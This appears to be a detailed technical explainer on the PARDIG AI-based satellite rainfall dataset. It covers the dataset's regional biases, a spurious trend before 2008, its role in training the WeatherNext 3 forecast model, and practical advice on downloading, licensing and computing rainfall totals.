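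A dataset can show light rain about as often as the radar does but in the wrong places. At 0.2 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT still has a higher CSI than IMERG Final in all three regions. The light rain PARDIG misses is a concern for counting dry days or studying drizzle, but it probably has little effect on flood estimates.

PARDIG-NRT's error for very heavy rain differs between regions. In Europe, it shows at least 25 mm of rain in an hour about a third as often as radar does. In Japan, it shows that much about 10% more often than radar, and 50 mm an hour about twice as often. A single correction factor for extreme rain would therefore make the estimates worse in some regions.

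### The years before 2008

PARDIG-LR shows too little rain in its early years. Between 60° north and south, its average rainfall for 2001 to 2005 is 13% lower than for 2016 to 2023, and 17% lower over land. The average rises between 2006 and 2008, and for 2008 to 2013 it is within 1% of the 2016 to 2023 average. There is no jump in 2014, when the training data begin. Shalev and colleagues give no averages for 1999 and 2000.

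The researchers think the main cause is that fewer microwave sounders were in orbit in the early 2000s and the geostationary satellites had older cameras. The network was also trained only on data since 2014, so few of its training inputs were this sparse. The launch dates of the Microwave Humidity Sounder, one of the instruments that PARDIG-LR uses, are consistent with this explanation. The first flew in 2005 and a second followed in late 2006. Nobody has tested the explanation, but a simple test would be to remove microwave data from a recent year until its coverage matched that of 2001, run PARDIG-LR again and see whether the average fell by about 13%.

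The shift would create a false trend. If rainfall never changed and the average for 2016 to 2023 were set at 100, PARDIG-LR would show 87 in each year from 2001 to 2005, perhaps 91 in 2006 and 96 in 2007, and 100 from 2008 onward. A straight line fitted to the years 2001 to 2023 would rise by about 6.5% per decade, or about 8.5% over land, where the shortfall is 17%. Physics and climate models suggest that global precipitation should rise by only about 1 to 3% for each degree of warming, or well under 1% per decade at the current pace of warming, so the false trend would hide the real one.

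A statistical test might not reveal the problem, because the false trend is large and regular compared with the differences between ordinary years and would probably count as highly significant. Starting in 2008 avoids this particular shift but leaves a much shorter record, in which a few wet or dry years can change the result.

### How steady other datasets are

ERA5 and IMERG have had no comparable shift in their global averages since 2001. NASA keeps IMERG steady by calibrating its sensors against each other across the change from TRMM to GPM. IMERG Final also uses monthly gauge data over land.

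MSWEP-GC has a later break than PARDIG-LR. Its average for 2001 to 2013 is 7–10% lower than for 2016 to 2023, and it steps upward in 2014 and 2015. Shalev and colleagues attribute the increase to the new inputs of the GPM era and say that MSWEP's release notes document it.

Wang and colleagues, however, report almost no trend in MSWEP's average land rainfall from 1979 to 2024. The annual total, 825 mm, rose by 0.13 mm each year. If the record were otherwise flat, a step of 7–10% in 2014 and 2015 would produce a trend at least ten times as large. Either rainfall in the earlier decades offsets the step, or the two groups used different releases. A record can therefore contain jumps even if its long-term trend is flat.

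Regional trends can also be unreliable when the global average is steady. Wang and colleagues found a marked decline in rainfall over Central Africa in MSWEP and traced it to changes in the observations that ECMWF uses for ERA5. ERA5's global average does not reveal this problem.

Some datasets are designed for long-term consistency more than detail. The daily version of the Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP) dataset uses IMERG's half-hourly estimates but is designed to give a steady record rather than the most accurate value in each grid cell. PERSIANN-CDR uses infrared images from GridSat-B1, as PARDIG-LR does, and its monthly totals agree with GPCP's. It covers more than 30 years, according to the Climate Data Guide's *PERSIANN-CDR* page, but has only daily values, may miss short, intense storms and stops at 60° north and south. Both datasets are better starting points than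 PARDIG-LR for studying trends in yearly rainfall, but they can't show whether hourly cloudbursts have become more common.

### Changes within PARDIG-NRT

PARDIG-NRT's accuracy has changed since 2016, although its global average has been steady. Over the United States, its CSI at 15 mm an hour has risen from about 0.16 to about 0.25, perhaps because of better satellite images.

The higher score doesn't prove that PARDIG-NRT now shows more heavy rain. If it always showed heavy rain exactly as often as the radar did, a rise in CSI from 0.16 to 0.25 would mean that it placed 40% of the heavy cells correctly instead of 28%, with no change in their number. But better images could also lead the network to assign higher probabilities to heavy rain, so that more points reach the threshold and the count rises even if the weather stays the same.

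Shalev and colleagues don't publish yearly counts of heavy cells, so researchers should check PARDIG-NRT's counts before reporting a trend in American cloudbursts, for example by comparing them with the radar's. For 2016 to 2023, they could also check whether PARDIG-LR shows the same change.

### Joining the two records

Shalev and colleagues write that users can join PARDIG-LR and PARDIG-NRT into one consistent series from 2008 to the present. From 2016 to 2023, when both exist, their global averages are 0.106 and 0.108 mm an hour, a difference of less than 2%. Their extreme rates are also similar. Weighted by area, only one cell-hour in 100,000 exceeds 57.0 mm an hour in PARDIG-LR and 58.9 in PARDIG-NRT.

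Part of this agreement is by design, because the researchers set the probability thresholds partly to keep the two versions consistent. The agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the two versions respond the same way to a change in the weather.

PARDIG-NRT's rainy area is also about 14% larger than PARDIG-LR's, so a count of rainy hours could jump where the two records meet. Over land near the equator, PARDIG-LR averages about 0.25 mm an hour, while PARDIG-NRT and most other datasets average 0.27 to 0.29. Someone using both records to study the Congo or Amazon basin could mistake this difference of roughly 10% for a real increase in rainfall.

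Users can correct for this with the eight years of overlap by dividing PARDIG-NRT's average by PARDIG-LR's for each region and month, then multiplying the older record by the result. If PARDIG-LR averages 0.25 mm an hour in a region and PARDIG-NRT averages 0.28, the factor is 1.12. This corrects the average but not the number of rainy hours, because a dry hour stays dry. Researchers studying dry spells or storm frequency would need to adjust the whole range of rainfall rates or use only one version.

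## Do the datasets improve weather forecasts?

WeatherNext 3, Google DeepMind's global forecasting model, starts its forecasts partly from SatWeave's satellite images and learned to predict rain partly from PARDIG. The rain forecasts it learned from PARDIG match American radar better than those it learned from IMERG Final or ECMWF's rainfall. Fresh satellite images also give it two to three hours of extra lead time. Google's own researchers ran all of these tests, which left out very heavy rain, where PARDIG's relative lead over other datasets is largest.

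### How data enter a forecast model

A forecast model needs a description of the current weather to start from. ECMWF's description, called an analysis, combines observations with a short forecast. Most global AI models also start from an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI model that skips this step and forecasts directly from observations. ECMWF announced in November that it was starting to run this model in real time.

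During training, an AI model also needs a record of what happened next to check its predictions against. For rain, that record has usually been the rainfall that ECMWF's model calculates, so AI models have learned to reproduce that model's errors, such as too much light rain.

Data for starting a forecast must arrive within hours, but training data can arrive months later, so IMERG Final is usable for training despite its long delay. WeatherNext 3 trains on both PARDIG and IMERG Final. Google DeepMind considered both too slow for starting live forecasts, so the model uses an 11-channel version of the satellite mosaic instead, which is about an hour old.

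### A new forecast every hour

Google launched WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini, Maps and Google Cloud among the products that use it. Google DeepMind describes it as the first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour. Each forecast covers 15 days and consists of an ensemble of 64 versions that show a range of possible weather.

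Most global models start a new forecast only every six hours, when a new analysis is due. ECMWF's analysis includes observations from up to three hours after the time it describes, and the centre needs about three more hours to produce and publish it. The analysis for 06:00 therefore appears at about 12:00 and remains the newest until about 18:00, by which time its age has grown from 6 to 12 hours.

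WeatherNext 3 fills part of this gap with satellite images. At 14:00, for example, the newest analysis is from 06:00 and the newest image is from 13:00. The model takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from the 06:00 analysis, which describes the weather at 08:00, and adds hourly images from 08:00 to 13:00. It also uses the analysis data and images from the preceding six hours. At 15:00, it can do the same with data from one hour later.

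The model then predicts the weather in six-hour steps, with hourly detail for rain and surface weather. It also predicts the satellite images and feeds them back in at the next step, along with its rain estimates, so information from the real images can influence later parts of the forecast. No real PARDIG or IMERG maps are available at the start of a forecast, so Google DeepMind hid these maps from the model 90% of the time in training to teach it to work without them.

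To measure the benefit of hourly starts, the researchers compared WeatherNext 3 with the same model starting only every six hours. They allowed seven hours for the data to arrive and the forecast to run. At 16:00, the latest available forecast for 18:00 would be one that started from 09:00 with hourly starts, or from 06:00 with six-hourly starts. The first uses satellite images up to 14:00 and the second only up to 11:00.

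Starting forecasts every hour instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time, the time between a forecast's start and the moment it describes. A forecast with hourly starts was about as accurate as a six-hourly one was for a moment two to three hours earlier. The latest hourly forecast is zero to five hours newer than the latest six-hourly one, depending on the time of day, so the gain is close to the average difference of 2.5 hours. The benefit was clearest early in the forecast, when a few hours matter most for fast-growing storms.

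This test shows how much newer images help, but not how much satellite images help in total, because both versions of the model used satellite images. Google DeepMind didn't publish a test of WeatherNext 3 without images. It found particularly large improvements over WeatherNext 2, the previous model, in forecasts of humidity at middle and upper levels of the atmosphere. The satellites' water-vapour channels respond to humidity at those levels, so the images probably helped, but the new model is also larger and was trained on more data.

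### How CRPS measures error

The main score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with the measured rain. Lower scores are better. For an ensemble of M forecasts, the formula is:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here y is the measured rain, and xᵢ and xⱼ are individual forecasts. The first term is the average error of the forecasts. The second subtracts half the average difference between them, so that an ensemble gets some credit for showing uncertainty.

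Suppose 4 mm of rain falls. Four small ensembles would score as follows:

| Forecasts | Average error | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 and 10 mm | 3 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm |
| 7, 7, 7 and 7 mm | 3 mm | 0 mm | 3 mm |
| 0, 0, 20 and 20 mm | 10 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| 9, 10, 10 and 11 mm | 6 mm | 0.4 mm | 5.6 mm |

The first two ensembles have the same average error, but the first scores better because its forecasts surround the true value. More spread doesn't always help, as in the third ensemble, because it can raise the average error by more than the credit for spread. If all the forecasts are the same, CRPS is the size of their error.

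WeatherNext 3 was trained to minimise CRPS, while ECMWF's physical ensemble, ENS, calculates the weather from physical laws. This may give WeatherNext 3 some advantage over ENS on CRPS. It matters less when comparing WeatherNext 3's rain outputs with each other, because they were all trained the same way.

### Training on PARDIG

WeatherNext 3 makes three rain forecasts at once, each from a part of the network trained on a different dataset: ECMWF's rainfall, IMERG Final or PARDIG. The rest of the network is shared, so all three forecasts start from the same data. This makes them easier to compare than forecasts from different models.

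Shalev and colleagues report that, at a lead time of six hours, the PARDIG output's CRPS against six-hour totals from American radar was about 15% lower than the IMERG output's and 30% lower than that of the output trained on ECMWF's rainfall. They say the PARDIG output also did better at other rain intensities and over other periods. If the ECMWF-trained output's CRPS is set to 100, the IMERG output's is about 82 and the PARDIG output's is 70, so more than half of the improvement comes from replacing ECMWF's rainfall with a satellite-based dataset, and the rest from choosing PARDIG instead of IMERG Final.

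But the six-hour result is weak evidence about forecasts that people can use. A forecast takes about seven hours to become available, so the first six hours are over before anyone sees it. For a forecast that starts at 00:00, the first six-hour total covers 00:00 to 06:00, and the model has satellite images from 00:00 to 05:00. At this lead time, WeatherNext 3 mostly estimates rain from images of the clouds that produced it, much as PARDIG does. The advantage over IMERG could be smaller when the model has to predict rain from clouds that have not yet formed.

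Google DeepMind gives percentages only for early lead times, but it reports that both the PARDIG and IMERG outputs had better Brier scores than WeatherNext 2 and ENS throughout the forecast, at thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm in six hours. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The PARDIG output had the best (lowest) Brier scores against both American radar and rain gauges.

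CRPS gives a more mixed picture of the two satellite-based outputs:

| Test | PARDIG output compared with IMERG output |
|---|---|
| US radar, 6-hour totals, 2024 | More accurate |
| Rain gauges, 24-hour totals, 2024 | About equal |
| IMERG Final, 6-hour totals, 2024 | Less accurate |
| US radar, 6-hour totals, July–August 2026 | More accurate |
| Rain gauges, 6- and 24-hour totals, July–August 2026 | About equal |

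The IMERG output does best when IMERG is the reference because it was trained to imitate IMERG. Radar and gauges are fairer references. Over the United States, both favor PARDIG, but the gauges show no clear gain in CRPS. One possible reason is that daily totals hide errors in the timing of rain within the day, which PARDIG captures better than IMERG. This can't explain the similar result for six-hour totals in 2026, although that test covered only six weeks, from 1 July to 11 August, and its rain scores were noisy.

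The 2026 test also included AIFS ENS, ECMWF's own AI ensemble. It did better than WeatherNext 2 and ENS against the gauges, but both satellite-based outputs of WeatherNext 3 did substantially better still. Google DeepMind had trained this version of the model on data up to 30 June, before the test period began.

The WeatherNext 3 paper also reports larger improvements, but they are weaker evidence that PARDIG helps. The model's PARDIG output had a lower CRPS than WeatherNext 2 and ENS, by up to 60% when measured against IMERG, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. However, WeatherNext 3 had satellite images from the first few hours of the forecast period and had been trained on IMERG, while the other two models had neither advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of PARDIG from the effects of the images, the IMERG training and a larger model.

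### Heavy rain and rain over large areas

Nobody has shown that PARDIG's advantage in heavy rain leads to better forecasts. Google DeepMind stopped its Brier score tests at 4 mm in six hours, an ordinary wet spell, because heavier rain was too rare for reliable results. The improvements over WeatherNext 2 were largest near the boundary between rain and no rain. That helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, but flood forecasters need to predict totals of 50 or 100 mm.

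The tests give some support for using the forecasts over larger areas, such as river basins. The researchers recalculated CRPS using the average and the highest rainfall in patches of different sizes. WeatherNext 3's advantage over ENS did not shrink systematically as the patches grew. However, they scored the forecasts against IMERG, which WeatherNext 3 had been trained on.

Individual forecasts in the PARDIG output also have visible flaws, including hexagonal patterns that follow the network's internal mesh and abrupt changes in rainfall from one six-hour step to the next. These patterns arise because almost every point is scored separately in training, so the model can score well even if neighbouring points are inconsistent. They are stronger in the PARDIG output than in the IMERG output, probably because PARDIG's rain is sharper. They are weaker in the ensemble median, which makes it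 safer to use than a single forecast.

WeatherNext 3's probabilities are more reliable than its individual maps. When it forecasts a certain chance of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours, that much rain falls about that often, throughout the 15-day forecast. WeatherNext 2 and ENS are overconfident by the same measure. But this comparison again used IMERG as the reference, which favours WeatherNext 3.

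### What the comparison leaves open

WeatherNext 3 was trained on a slightly earlier version of PARDIG than the public one. Shalev and colleagues say the two versions' networks and inputs were very similar, so the public version would probably give similar results, but they have not published a test of this.

The shared network also makes it hard to isolate PARDIG's effect. Anything the network learned from PARDIG could also improve its IMERG output, making the difference between the two outputs too small. On the other hand, the researchers weighted errors in the PARDIG output at 0.75, compared with 0.543 for IMERG and 0.05 for ECMWF's rainfall, so training put more emphasis on reducing PARDIG errors. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one with PARDIG and one with IMERG.

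Radar tests outside the United States would help too. Google DeepMind didn't test WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts against European or Japanese radar, although many of the same researchers tested PARDIG against both. The global gauge test includes other regions, but gauges are concentrated in wealthy countries. PARDIG's benefit to forecasts in Africa or South Asia is therefore still unclear.

### Global MetNet

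Most of the accurate systems for short-term forecasting, or nowcasting, start from ground radar. Google built an earlier model, Global MetNet, specifically for places without radar. Agrawal and colleagues presented it in October 2025. It predicts rain for the next 12 hours in 15-minute steps, on a grid of about 5 km.

Global MetNet instead uses the mosaic that preceded SatWeave. It takes three sets of images, half an hour apart, and the latest available HRES data. A convolutional network then estimates the probability of different rain rates at each place and time. A forecast takes less than a minute once the data are available, so it can reflect new storms much sooner than an HRES forecast, which takes about six hours to publish. When the paper appeared, Google was already using Global MetNet in Search for millions of people.

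The researchers trained the network mainly to predict CORRA, the satellite radar product that PARDIG was also trained on. For a three-hour forecast, for example, they compared the network's prediction with whatever rain the GPM satellite measured three hours after the forecast's start time. They also trained the network on IMERG Final and on ground radar from the United States, Europe and Japan.

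Researchers tested Global MetNet on data from June 2023 to May 2024, comparing it only with HRES forecasts that would already have been available. For rain one hour ahead, this meant HRES's seven-hour forecast. At a threshold of 0.2 mm an hour, Global MetNet's CSI was about 0.18 higher than HRES's worldwide for the first hour. It also did better than HRES at higher rainfall rates and longer lead times.

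Part of this lead came from correcting HRES's errors rather than from satellite images. To separate the two, the researchers trained the same kind of network with only HRES data as input and CORRA as the target. This corrected version did better than HRES itself. Global MetNet still beat it, but at 0.2 mm an hour the gap was smaller for forecasts about 12 hours ahead than for shorter ones. This comparison is the closest available test of what the satellite images add, and it suggests that they help most in the first few hours.

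The largest benefit was in the tropics. At most lead times and rain rates, Global MetNet's CSI in the tropics matched or exceeded HRES's CSI in the middle latitudes, where weather models usually do better. In one case, HRES almost completely missed a cluster of thunderstorms over West Africa in April 2024, while Global MetNet predicted the rain in roughly the right place.

Global MetNet also had a higher CSI than HRRR, NOAA's detailed model for the United States, when the researchers compared both with American radar. Global MetNet took no radar data as input, but its training targets included American radar, so the researchers' description of this as a success without ground radar is true only of the inputs. A version that also took radar data as input did better for up to six hours ahead, but only in regions with radar.

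Global MetNet's main weakness is that it forecasts heavy rain too often. The researchers chose the probability thresholds that gave the highest CSI, which led to more false alarms. When Cyclone Remal crossed the Bay of Bengal in May 2024, Global MetNet predicted the heavy rain that HRES underestimated, but it also forecast rain in the dry gaps between the rain bands. Agrawal and colleagues argue that too many warnings are better than too few. That may be true for a rare cyclone, but people could start to ignore a system that often warns of heavy rain that doesn't come.

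### Forecast models from other groups

As of 5 December 2026, no group outside Google appears to have reported results from a forecast or flood model trained on PARDIG or SatWeave. The datasets were released only recently, so the lack of results is not evidence that they are hard to use.

Repeating the full WeatherNext 3 experiment would be expensive. Google DeepMind trained two copies of the network, each for almost a week, and used the equivalent of one chip running for nearly 14 years. But a smaller regional model would be enough to compare PARDIG with IMERG as training data. WeatherNext 3 needs only one satellite image an hour, so the images in the public SatWeave archive are frequent enough, even after the change to hourly images in 2026.

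Flood models would test PARDIG's value more directly. A research group could train the same river model on PARDIG and on IMERG, then compare the two versions' predictions with river levels measured in years left out of training. River level measurements don't depend on radar or rain gauges, but errors in the river model could hide some of the difference between the datasets.

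## How can the data be obtained and used correctly?

Anyone can download PARDIG's rain maps from Google and use them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The maps appear two to eight hours after the moment they show, which is soon enough for studying large rivers, crops and past storms but not for flash-flood warnings. Each map shows the rate of precipitation at one moment, so users have to convert the rates before comparing them with rainfall totals.

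### Where the files are

Google keeps both versions of PARDIG in a bucket (a top-level folder) called pardig_1 on Google Cloud Storage, its file-hosting service. The NRT folder contains PARDIG-NRT, including the newest maps, and the LR folder contains PARDIG-LR. According to Shalev and colleagues, the two historical archives are also in Earth Engine, Google's online service for analysing maps and satellite data.

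Earth Engine is the easier choice for finding, for example, one district's average rainfall last August, because Google's computers do the calculation and the user downloads only the result. Google charges businesses for using Earth Engine, even when the data are free. Cloud Storage is the better choice for today's maps, because Google publishes the live stream there.

Google restricts access to its weather forecasts more than to PARDIG. Users have to fill in a form to get live WeatherNext 3 forecasts, and Google says approval typically takes five to seven business days. Shalev and colleagues describe no such step for PARDIG.

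Google DeepMind calls both datasets open, but the PARDIG paper's statement on data access and licensing covers only the rain maps and refers readers to a separate Google guide for SatWeave. Users should check that guide for the licence and the update delay before republishing the images or building a live service on them. The half-hour delay mentioned earlier applies to the images Google feeds into PARDIG, and the public images could take longer.

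### Two layouts for the same maps

PARDIG's files are in the Zarr format, which divides the data into compressed blocks called chunks. A program downloads only the chunks it needs, but it must download each one in full. The shape of the chunks therefore affects how much data the program downloads, so Google stores PARDIG in one layout for global maps and another for time series.

Suppose each chunk in the map layout holds one global map, and each chunk in the time-series layout holds a full year for a square of 10 by 10 grid cells. At 4 bytes a value and before compression, two simple requests would need these downloads:

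| Request | Map layout | Time-series layout |
|---|---|---|
| One global map | 26 MB | 908 GB |
| One year of rain at one place | 908 GB | 14 MB |

Google's actual chunks may have other sizes, but the wrong layout will still be much slower for either request.

Google's guide to the WeatherNext 3 forecasts, which are also in Zarr, recommends opening the files with Xarray, a free Python library. Xarray first reads only a description of the data. The user then selects a region and a period, and Xarray downloads the chunks that contain them. Loading the data before making a selection can start a download of the whole archive.

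Longitude in the WeatherNext files runs eastward from 0° to 360°, so New York is at about 286° instead of −74°. If PARDIG's files use the same convention, a user who asks for −74° may get an empty result or an error. The user would also have to select a region that crosses the Greenwich meridian, such as western Europe, in two parts and join them.

Downloads can also cost money. For the full WeatherNext ensemble, Google charges users to move data out of its data centre in the eastern United States, unless they process it in the same region. PARDIG's bucket may have different rules, so users should check them before copying terabytes of data.

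### How much data there is

Each global map has 6.48 million cells and takes up about 26 MB at 4 bytes a value. PARDIG-NRT has 96 maps a day, or about 2.5 GB, which adds up to 0.9 TB a year. The archive from January 2016 to early December 2026 would take up nearly 10 TB before compression. If PARDIG-LR's 25 years are hourly, they add another 5.7 TB.

The stored files are probably much smaller, because PARDIG shows rain over only about 7% of the globe in a typical hour, and long runs of zeros compress very well.

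Few users need data for the whole globe. A river basin of 100,000 square kilometres near the equator, about the size of Iceland, covers roughly 800 cells. Ten years of 15-minute maps for that basin take up a little over 1 GB.

### The licence and the credits

Google publishes PARDIG under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data, including in products they sell. An insurer could use PARDIG to decide when to pay farmers after a drought, and a company could train a commercial forecasting model on it. Google can stop publishing new maps, but it can't withdraw the licence from people who already have copies and follow the licence's terms.

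Anyone who shares the data must name the source, link to the licence and say whether they changed it. They must also keep any copyright notices and disclaimers that came with the data. They must not suggest that Google endorses their work, or use legal terms or technical locks to stop others from using the data as the licence allows.

The credits should also cover the ECMWF data among PARDIG's inputs. In their paper, Shalev and colleagues name ECMWF as the copyright holder and source, cite CC BY 4.0, and explain that they regridded the data and used only part of them. They add that ECMWF accepts no liability for errors. Anyone who republishes PARDIG's maps would be wise to cover the same points. For a map of daily totals, the credit could read "PARDIG-NRT, Google DeepMind, CC BY 4.0, converted to daily totals. Based on ECMWF HRES data." For PARDIG-LR, it would name ERA5 instead of HRES.

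### What Google has not released with the maps

Shalev and colleagues offer only the final rain rates. Their data access statement does not list any code, a trained network or the probabilities they calculate the rates from.

Users can't work out the probabilities from the maps. A point appears dry whether the network gives it a 1% or a 31% chance of light rain, because both are below PARDIG-NRT's threshold of 32%. Someone deciding whether to inspect a dam might want to know which it was. Users also can't choose their own thresholds, such as a lower one that would catch more cloudbursts but also cause more false alarms.

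Without the trained network, other researchers can't produce maps on a finer grid or test what happens when an input is missing. They therefore can't directly check whether the lack of microwave data caused PARDIG-LR's low rainfall before 2008. The paper describes the network and its training in enough detail for another team to build a similar one, but that network would not give exactly the same results.

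### Four batches a day

PARDIG-NRT has a map for every 15 minutes, but Google publishes the maps in four batches a day. The timing depends on ECMWF's HRES forecasts, which start at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC.

The 06:00 forecast, for example, arrives at about 12:00. To estimate the rain around 05:00, PARDIG needs atmospheric data for 03:00 to 06:00, and the 06:00 data come from the new forecast. To estimate the rain around 10:00, it needs data for 08:00 to 11:00 and satellite images up to 11:30, which have just become available. It can't yet estimate the rain around 11:00, because it would need data for 12:00, which Google takes from the next forecast. The batch therefore has six reference times, from 05:00 to 10:00. Each produces four maps, for a total of 24 from 04:45 to 10:30.

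One of Google's TPU v5p chips produces four global maps in about three seconds. Loading the data, converting the probabilities and publishing the files bring the total to about ten minutes. If the whole batch appeared at 12:10, the 10:30 map would be 1 hour 40 minutes old and the 04:45 map almost seven and a half hours old.

In practice, publication takes slightly longer. On 7 November 2026, Shalev and colleagues measured delays of 2.2 to 7.6 hours, with an average of 4.9. That evening, one group of four maps was late because the satellite images took longer than usual to process.

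New batches arrive about every six hours. Just before each batch arrives, the newest available map is about eight hours old.

### Why PARDIG is too slow for flash-flood warnings

A flash flood usually comes within six hours of the rain that causes it, and often much sooner. The floods in Kerr County, Texas, struck before dawn on 4 July 2025. PARDIG tracked the storm better than IMERG Final did, but its maps would have come too late for a warning. On the present schedule, the maps for 23:45 to 05:30 local time would have appeared shortly after 07:00, when the river had already flooded.

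Shalev and colleagues suggest that Google could shorten the delay by using HRES forecasts for up to 12 hours ahead instead of waiting for each new one, though this would make the maps somewhat less accurate. The remaining delay would come mainly from the satellite images. PARDIG uses images from up to 90 minutes after the reference time, and these take about half an hour to arrive. With ten minutes for processing, each map would appear between about 1 hour 40 minutes and 2 hours 25 minutes after the moment it shows. That would remove the six-hour wait between batches but would still be too slow to warn of many flash floods. Ground radar and short-term forecasts are better suited to that.

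The developers describe PARDIG as an experimental AI system under active research. They provide its estimates "as-is" and say that they are not official severe weather warnings. To protect life and property, people should follow alerts from their national weather service and local emergency authorities.

The delay matters less for slower events. A flood on a large river can take days to travel downstream, so rainfall from this morning still helps predict the water level later in the week. The forecaster needs another source, such as ground radar or a short forecast, for the hours since the last map. Aid agencies can use PARDIG to see which districts a cyclone soaked overnight, and weather services can use it to check yesterday's forecasts.

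### How to calculate rainfall totals

PARDIG's values are rates in millimetres per hour, and each one applies to a single moment. To get a total, multiply each rate by the time it represents and add the results:

P = Σ rᵢ × Δt

Here rᵢ is the rate on each map and Δt is the time between maps, which is 0.25 hours for PARDIG-NRT. For a single hour, this is the same as averaging the four rates.

Suppose the maps for 13:15, 13:30, 13:45 and 14:00 show 2, 4, 8 and 6 mm an hour at one place. Their average is 5 mm an hour, so 5 mm fell in that hour. Adding the four rates without multiplying each by a quarter of an hour gives 20 mm, four times too much. Over a day, the same mistake turns 30 mm of rain into 120 mm and could make a wet day look like a disaster. The opposite mistake is to treat the average of all 96 maps as a daily total. That average is a rate per hour, so the user has to multiply it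 by 24.

Shalev and colleagues label each hourly total with the time the hour ends, so the 5 mm in the example is labeled 14:00. ERA5 uses the same convention for hourly rain, but IMERG labels each half-hour by its start. The three datasets can be compared for this hour by using the 14:00 values from PARDIG and ERA5 and the average of IMERG's rates for 13:00 and 13:30. A user who overlooks the different labels can shift one dataset by up to an hour and mistake the shift for an error in the rainfall.

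A slightly more accurate method also uses the map from the start of the hour. It assumes that the rate changes steadily from one map to the next:

P = (r₀ + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ + r₄) / 8

If the 13:00 map shows no rain, the total for the example is (0 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 6) / 8, or 4.25 mm. The difference from 5 mm is noticeable over one hour but almost disappears over a day, because only the first and last maps count differently.

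Some hourly totals take much longer to complete than others. The total for 11:00 needs the maps for 10:15, 10:30, 10:45 and 11:00. The first two arrive soon after 12:00, but the other two arrive with the next batch, soon after 18:00. A program that treats the missing maps as dry will underestimate the rain in that hour.

The 15-minute maps help when comparing PARDIG with daily rain gauge readings, which often cover 24 hours ending in the morning. India's weather service, for example, measures daily rainfall up to 08:30 local time (03:00 UTC). A matching PARDIG total uses the 96 maps from 03:15 UTC on one day to 03:00 UTC on the next.

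In averages over large areas, each grid cell should count in proportion to the cosine of its latitude, because cells get narrower toward the poles. A simple average of all the cells would give the regions beyond 67° north and south, where PARDIG's estimates are extrapolations, about 26% of the weight instead of 8%.

### Which dataset to use

| Purpose | Good starting point | Main thing to check |
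|---|---|---|
| Hourly flood model | PARDIG-NRT | Total rainfall against local gauges |
| Daily flood model in Europe | MSWEP-GC | The hour at which each gauge's day ends |
| Storm since 2016 | PARDIG-NRT | Ground radar, where it exists |
| Storm from 2008 to 2015 | PARDIG-LR | Fine detail, because the inputs are coarse |
| Training a forecast model | PARDIG-NRT | Information from after the forecast's start |
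| Trends in yearly rainfall | GPCP or PERSIANN-CDR | Changes in the satellites and gauges used |
| Snow or polar precipitation | ERA5 | Local snow measurements |

**Flood models.** Hydrologists adjust a river model's settings until its river flow matches past measurements, so the settings partly compensate for errors in the rainfall data. If a dataset shows 10% too little rain, the adjusted model may compensate with too little evaporation, and it will then predict too much water when run with a wetter dataset. A team that plans to run its model on PARDIG-NRT should therefore also adjust it with PARDIG-NRT, which now covers almost eleven years. A team that needs more years can add PARDIG-LR from 2008, after correcting for regional differences between the two versions.

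In cold regions, the model also has to distinguish rain from snow, because snow stays on the ground until it melts, but PARDIG gives only the total precipitation rate. IMERG's files include an estimate of whether precipitation is liquid or frozen, which NASA calculates from surface temperature, humidity and pressure. PARDIG users can make a similar estimate with temperatures from ERA5 or a local weather station.

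PARDIG-NRT is the natural choice for following a single storm because of its short time step, but ground radar shows more detail where it is available. Between 60° north and 60° south, users can compare PARDIG-NRT with Brempong and colleagues' Oya dataset, which is also in Earth Engine and has a map every 30 minutes. The models behind both datasets were trained on the same satellite radar, so agreement between them doesn't prove that both are right.

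PARDIG is safer as a target for a forecast model than as an input. A PARDIG map for 12:00 uses satellite images up to 13:30, so a model that uses that map to predict the rain at 13:00 has indirect information about clouds at 13:00 and later. It will score well on old data but do worse in real use, when the 12:00 map doesn't exist yet. Researchers can avoid this by using as inputs only the maps that Google would already have published when the forecast started. For a forecast starting at 12:00, the newest would usually be from about 04:30.

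**Climate trends.** Long records from individual gauges or radars, where they exist, are the safest source for changes in hourly cloudbursts, which GPCP and PERSIANN-CDR can't show. Where there are none, researchers could compare PARDIG-LR from 2008 onward with IMERG Final and treat a trend that appears in only one as doubtful.
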